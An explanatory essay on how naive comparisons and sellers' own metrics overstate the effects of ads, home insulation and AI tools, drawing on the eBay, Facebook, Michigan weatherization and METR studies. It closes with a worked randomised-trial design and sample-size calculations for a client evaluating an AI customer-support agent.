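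eBay discovered how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be when it stopped paying for ads that appeared when people searched for "eBay" on Microsoft's search engine. As Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in the supplement to *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, clicks from that search engine to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards. But eBay was still buying the same ads on Google, and clicks from Google had fallen too. After allowing for this, removing the ads had cost eBay only about 0.5% of the clicks. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free link instead.

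eBay then tested its other search ads by switching them off in some of the 210 US media markets and leaving them on elsewhere. A simple comparison of spending and sales had implied a return of more than 4,100%. The experiment put it at −63%, so eBay was losing 63 cents of every dollar in the short term. The ads did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on people who already shopped there often. A less famous company might have done better. eBay was the client in this case, and it could run the test because it controlled where it spent its money.

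### Facebook's experiments and the usual estimates

Facebook sells ads and also offers advertisers a free experiment to measure what the ads achieve. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 of these experiments from 2015 to check the methods advertisers use when they have no holdout group.

In one experiment, a retailer ran ads on Facebook for two weeks. Facebook randomly made 70% of the 25.5 million users in the experiment eligible to see the ads and kept the ads from the other 30%. Whenever the retailer's ad would have appeared for someone in that 30%, Facebook showed the next ad in the queue, which is what that person would have seen if the retailer had not advertised.

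Of the eligible users, 0.045% bought something, compared with 0.033% of the holdout group. (The paper multiplies all such rates by a secret constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between them.) Only 37% of eligible users actually saw an ad, so those users must account for the whole difference:

0.012 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.033 percentage points, using unrounded figures.

Users who saw an ad bought at a rate of 0.079%. Without it, they would have bought at about 0.046%, so the ads increased their purchases by 73%.

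Without a holdout group, the retailer might have compared eligible users who saw an ad with eligible users who didn't. Users who didn't see one bought at a rate of 0.025%, so the ads would have appeared to increase purchases by 216%, three times the true effect. (The paper gives 316%, but that seems to be the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) The comparison overstates the effect because Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, and many of them would have bought anyway.

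Statistical methods can adjust for differences such as age, location and activity on Facebook. For this retailer, some of them came very close to the true figure once they used all the available data, but they failed badly in other campaigns. In one, the experiment showed an increase of 2.4%, and the lowest of the other estimates was 1,306%. In another, the experiment also showed an increase of 2.4%, but most of the methods suggested that the ads had reduced purchases by 6% to 14%. An advertiser therefore couldn't have corrected the estimates with a standard discount.

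Fifteen campaigns is a small sample, and the researchers had not chosen them to be representative. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments chosen to represent large ones in the United States, and with more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried two methods. One matched users who saw the ad with similar users who didn't, and the other was a newer machine-learning technique. These are the median increases for three kinds of outcome:

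| Outcome | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, even the better method gave a median almost five times the experimental one. The paper attributes this more to the data than to the methods, because Facebook doesn't keep a full record of why each user saw each ad. Few clients of an AI vendor will have data as detailed as Facebook's. If staff send an AI support agent the easy questions, or confident customers choose to use it, comparing those cases with the rest is likely to overstate the agent's benefit in the same way.

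Facebook employees helped write both papers, although the results cast doubt on figures that make online ads look good. Facebook also benefits if advertisers trust its experiments, so its interests are mixed.

### Insulation that saved less than a third of the forecast

A seller can also report the improvement it expects without measuring the actual one. The US Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation, new furnaces and similar work in the homes of low-income families. Before the work starts, an auditor inspects the home and enters the details into software that forecasts the energy savings. The program funds only improvements whose forecast savings at least cover their cost.

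Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, compared these forecasts with energy bills in Michigan. Eligible families had a right to apply, so the researchers couldn't create an ordinary holdout group. They randomly chose about a quarter of 34,161 households and encouraged them to apply, with almost 7,000 home visits, more than 32,000 phone calls and help with the paperwork. Participation rose from less than 1% to about 6%.

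This is called a randomised encouragement design. Suppose average energy use falls by 0.75% more among the encouraged households than among the others, and five in every hundred had the work done only because of the campaign. If the campaign had no other effect on energy use, those five must account for the whole difference, so their own use fell by

0.75% ÷ 0.05 = 15%.

The real estimates were in this range, at 10% to 20% of monthly energy use. But the savings were only about 30% of what the program had forecast, and the work cost about twice as much as it saved. Fowlie and colleagues tested whether families had kept their homes warmer because heating now cost less, which could explain the shortfall. They sent staff to measure indoor temperatures on cold days and found no significant difference between homes with and without the improvements.

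The campaign persuaded few households, so Fowlie and colleagues also compared families who had received the work with applicants who had not. That comparison is less reliable because the two groups differed from the start. Fowlie and colleagues also mention a separate study of another home energy programme in which natural gas savings were 29% of the forecast, so the Michigan result was probably not an isolated case.

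According to a 2012 survey that the paper cites, regulators in 81% of US states with significant efficiency programmes used forecasts like these to measure savings. Energy companies also commissioned many evaluations of their own programmes, and could face penalties if the savings fell short. An AI vendor makes a similar forecast if it multiplies the number of conversations its agent handled by the minutes a person would have needed for each. The client's wage bill or its customers' waiting times would show whether the agent saved that time.

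### How a seller's own experiment can mislead

Random assignment doesn't remove a conflict of interest, because the seller may still choose what to measure. One of the 15 Facebook experiments tested ads for a financial services company. Among people who saw the ads, they increased visits to a particular web page by 1,517%, but the estimated increase in completed purchases was 1.3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A seller could truthfully publish only the first figure from this properly randomised experiment.

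Gordon and colleagues point out that people who hadn't seen an ad might not even have known how to reach such a page. A fair comparison needs an outcome that both groups can achieve. An AI vendor's count of resolutions falls even further short of this, because human staff can't produce a "Fin resolution" at all. A holdout group served by staff would score zero, however well the staff treated it.

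The seller may also choose which experiments to publish. Fourteen of the 15 campaigns measured purchases, and the median increase was about 2.5%. Six of the 14 results were not statistically significant. If Facebook had published only the other eight, the published median would have been 19%.

A single experiment can also make a product with no effect look effective. If the seller tests such a product on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. The seller can also keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Checking ten times at even intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. Such errors are common. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* describes research in which 57% of marketers analysed their experiments incorrectly.

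A third problem is that a randomised ad test can still show its two ads to different kinds of people. Facebook lets advertisers compare two ads by randomly dividing users into two groups, one for each ad. But its software then chooses who in each group sees the ad, and it selects different kinds of people for each one. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024), Braun and Schwartz describe their test of recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Ads for a job helping victims of domestic violence went to an audience that was 52.2% female, while ads showing a male patrol officer went to one that was 47.4% female.

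Gender is only one of the differences, and the software also uses many that advertisers can't see. These can even reverse the result. In an example from the paper, people are either "Poets" or "Quants", and ad A works better than ad B on both:

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in responses among Poets | 12 points | 8 points |
| Increase in responses among Quants | 31 points | 29 points |
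| Share of Quants among people shown the ad | 42% | 74% |
| Average increase | 20 points | 24 points |

Ad B appears to win because the software showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad.

Meta, Facebook's owner, has since published its own figures in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), which checked 3,204 experiments with a holdout group and 181,890 that compared ads without one. Differences between groups were statistically significant 5% of the time with a holdout group, the rate chance would produce, and 25% of the time without one.

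Burtch and colleagues regard the imbalance as intentional, because it tells an advertiser how each ad would perform in normal use, when the software also picks the audience. Braun and Schwartz agree that this information can be useful, as long as the software doesn't change after the test. They object when advertisers conclude that one message is more persuasive and then use it on posters or television. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) says the concern is that results are presented "as if they came from balanced experiments".

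Four of the five people who wrote Meta's study work for the company at least part-time, and three of them own its shares. But Braun and Schwartz, who have criticised Meta's tools, agree with Meta that a holdout test of a single ad measures the ad's effect on the people it reaches.

An AI vendor could create the same imbalance without meaning to. Suppose it randomly assigns customers to its old agent or its new one, and each agent transfers difficult conversations to staff. If the vendor compares only the conversations that each agent finished, the agent that transfers more of them may look better. The client can avoid this by comparing all the customers assigned to each agent, including those whom staff ended up helping.

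### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Users' opinions can't safely replace an experiment, even when the users have nothing to sell. In a trial published in July 2025, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

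The slowdown result is out of date. The tools were from early 2025, and METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was a large speed-up. The trial is still useful because it found a gap of almost 40 percentage points between what skilled people believed about their own work and what was measured. A client's staff could misjudge a new agent just as badly, in either direction.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

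METR also thought they were probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the comparison probably left out tasks on which AI would have helped a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

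Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only among the cases that enter the trial, so the results can still mislead if someone holds back the difficult ones. A client testing a support agent can largely prevent this by assigning customers automatically as they arrive.

### A trial of a support agent

A retailer that wants to know whether an agent helps its customers could run a trial like this:

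1. The retailer writes down one main outcome in advance: the share of customers who contact it again about the same problem within seven days, through any channel. It also fixes the number of customers and the end date.
2. Its own software randomly assigns each customer on first contact. Anyone who comes back stays in the same group.
3. One group gets the agent, which can hand over to staff as usual. The holdout group gets whatever service the retailer would provide without the agent.
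4. The retailer finds repeat contacts in its own records. Someone who doesn't know which group a customer was in decides whether the problem was the same.
5. The retailer compares everyone assigned to each group and reports the result even if it is disappointing.

The vendor runs the agent but doesn't choose the cases, define the outcome or count it.

The number of customers depends on how small a difference the retailer wants to detect. Suppose 20% of the holdout group will contact it again and the agent reduces this to 18%. The retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% level of significance. The number it needs in each group is

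n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82] ÷ (0.20 − 0.18)²

= 7.84 × 0.3076 ÷ 0.0004

≈ 6,030.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance affects each group's result. If the trial finds rates of exactly 20% and 18%, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The retailer would know that the agent probably helps, but not precisely by how much.

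The retailer would need a far larger trial to detect a smaller effect, with about 24,600 customers in each group for a fall from 20% to 19%. A small holdout group also makes the trial longer. If only a tenth of customers go into it, the original trial needs about 3,460 in the holdout group and 31,100 with the agent, nearly three times the total for equal groups.

Many clients buy an agent mainly to save money and would be satisfied if customers were no worse off. They should design the trial to test for that, because a small trial that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that customers are no worse off. If the true rate is 20% in both groups, a client needs about 25,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than one percentage point.

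Customers who give up don't write again, so an agent that exhausted their patience could do well on repeat contact. The retailer can guard against this by also checking whether refunds went through and how many customers in each group bought from it again. It could also phone a random sample of both groups to ask whether the problem was solved.

The contract has to allow such testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a leading law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of its system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies have more protection because government rules require their contracts to let them test the AI they buy. A private client has to negotiate that right, preferably before signing.

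### Spillovers, new versions and agents nobody can withhold

The agent may affect the holdout group too. If it takes over half the incoming questions, staff have more time for everyone else, and the holdout group gets better service than it would have without the agent, so the trial understates the benefit. If the retailer cuts staff as soon as the trial begins, the holdout group waits longer and the agent looks better than it is. Keeping the same number of staff per customer in the holdout group as before the trial would avoid both errors.

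Another solution is to assign whole regions or call centres, as eBay did with media markets. But customers in the same place tend to have similar experiences, so each one adds less information. If each centre serves 200 customers in the trial and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.01, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 3,

to about 18,000 in each group. The retailer would also need enough centres for the luck of the draw to even out.

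A client with 2,000 new customers asking for help each month would need six months to reach 12,060, and the vendor may replace the agent's underlying model before then. The client could ask the vendor to freeze the version, but it would then go without improvements. It could also record the date of every change and permanently keep a small holdout group, which would show whether the agent's advantage was growing or shrinking. Several small clients with similar customers could finish sooner by pooling their results, if they first agreed on which outcome to measure.

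Sometimes a client can't withhold the agent, perhaps because it has promised the service to everyone or has no staff left to answer the holdout group. If it is introducing the agent gradually, it can randomly choose which branches get the agent first and compare them with those still waiting.

If the agent is already available to all customers, the client can copy the Michigan study and randomly invite some of them to use it. If the invitation raises use from 40% to 60%, it changes the behaviour of only a fifth of the invited group, so a two-point benefit for those customers appears as a difference of 0.4 points between the groups. Detecting that difference would take about 25 times as many customers as detecting the full two points, or roughly 150,000 in each group. A large bank might have that many, but a small retailer would do better to test the agent before making it available to everyone.
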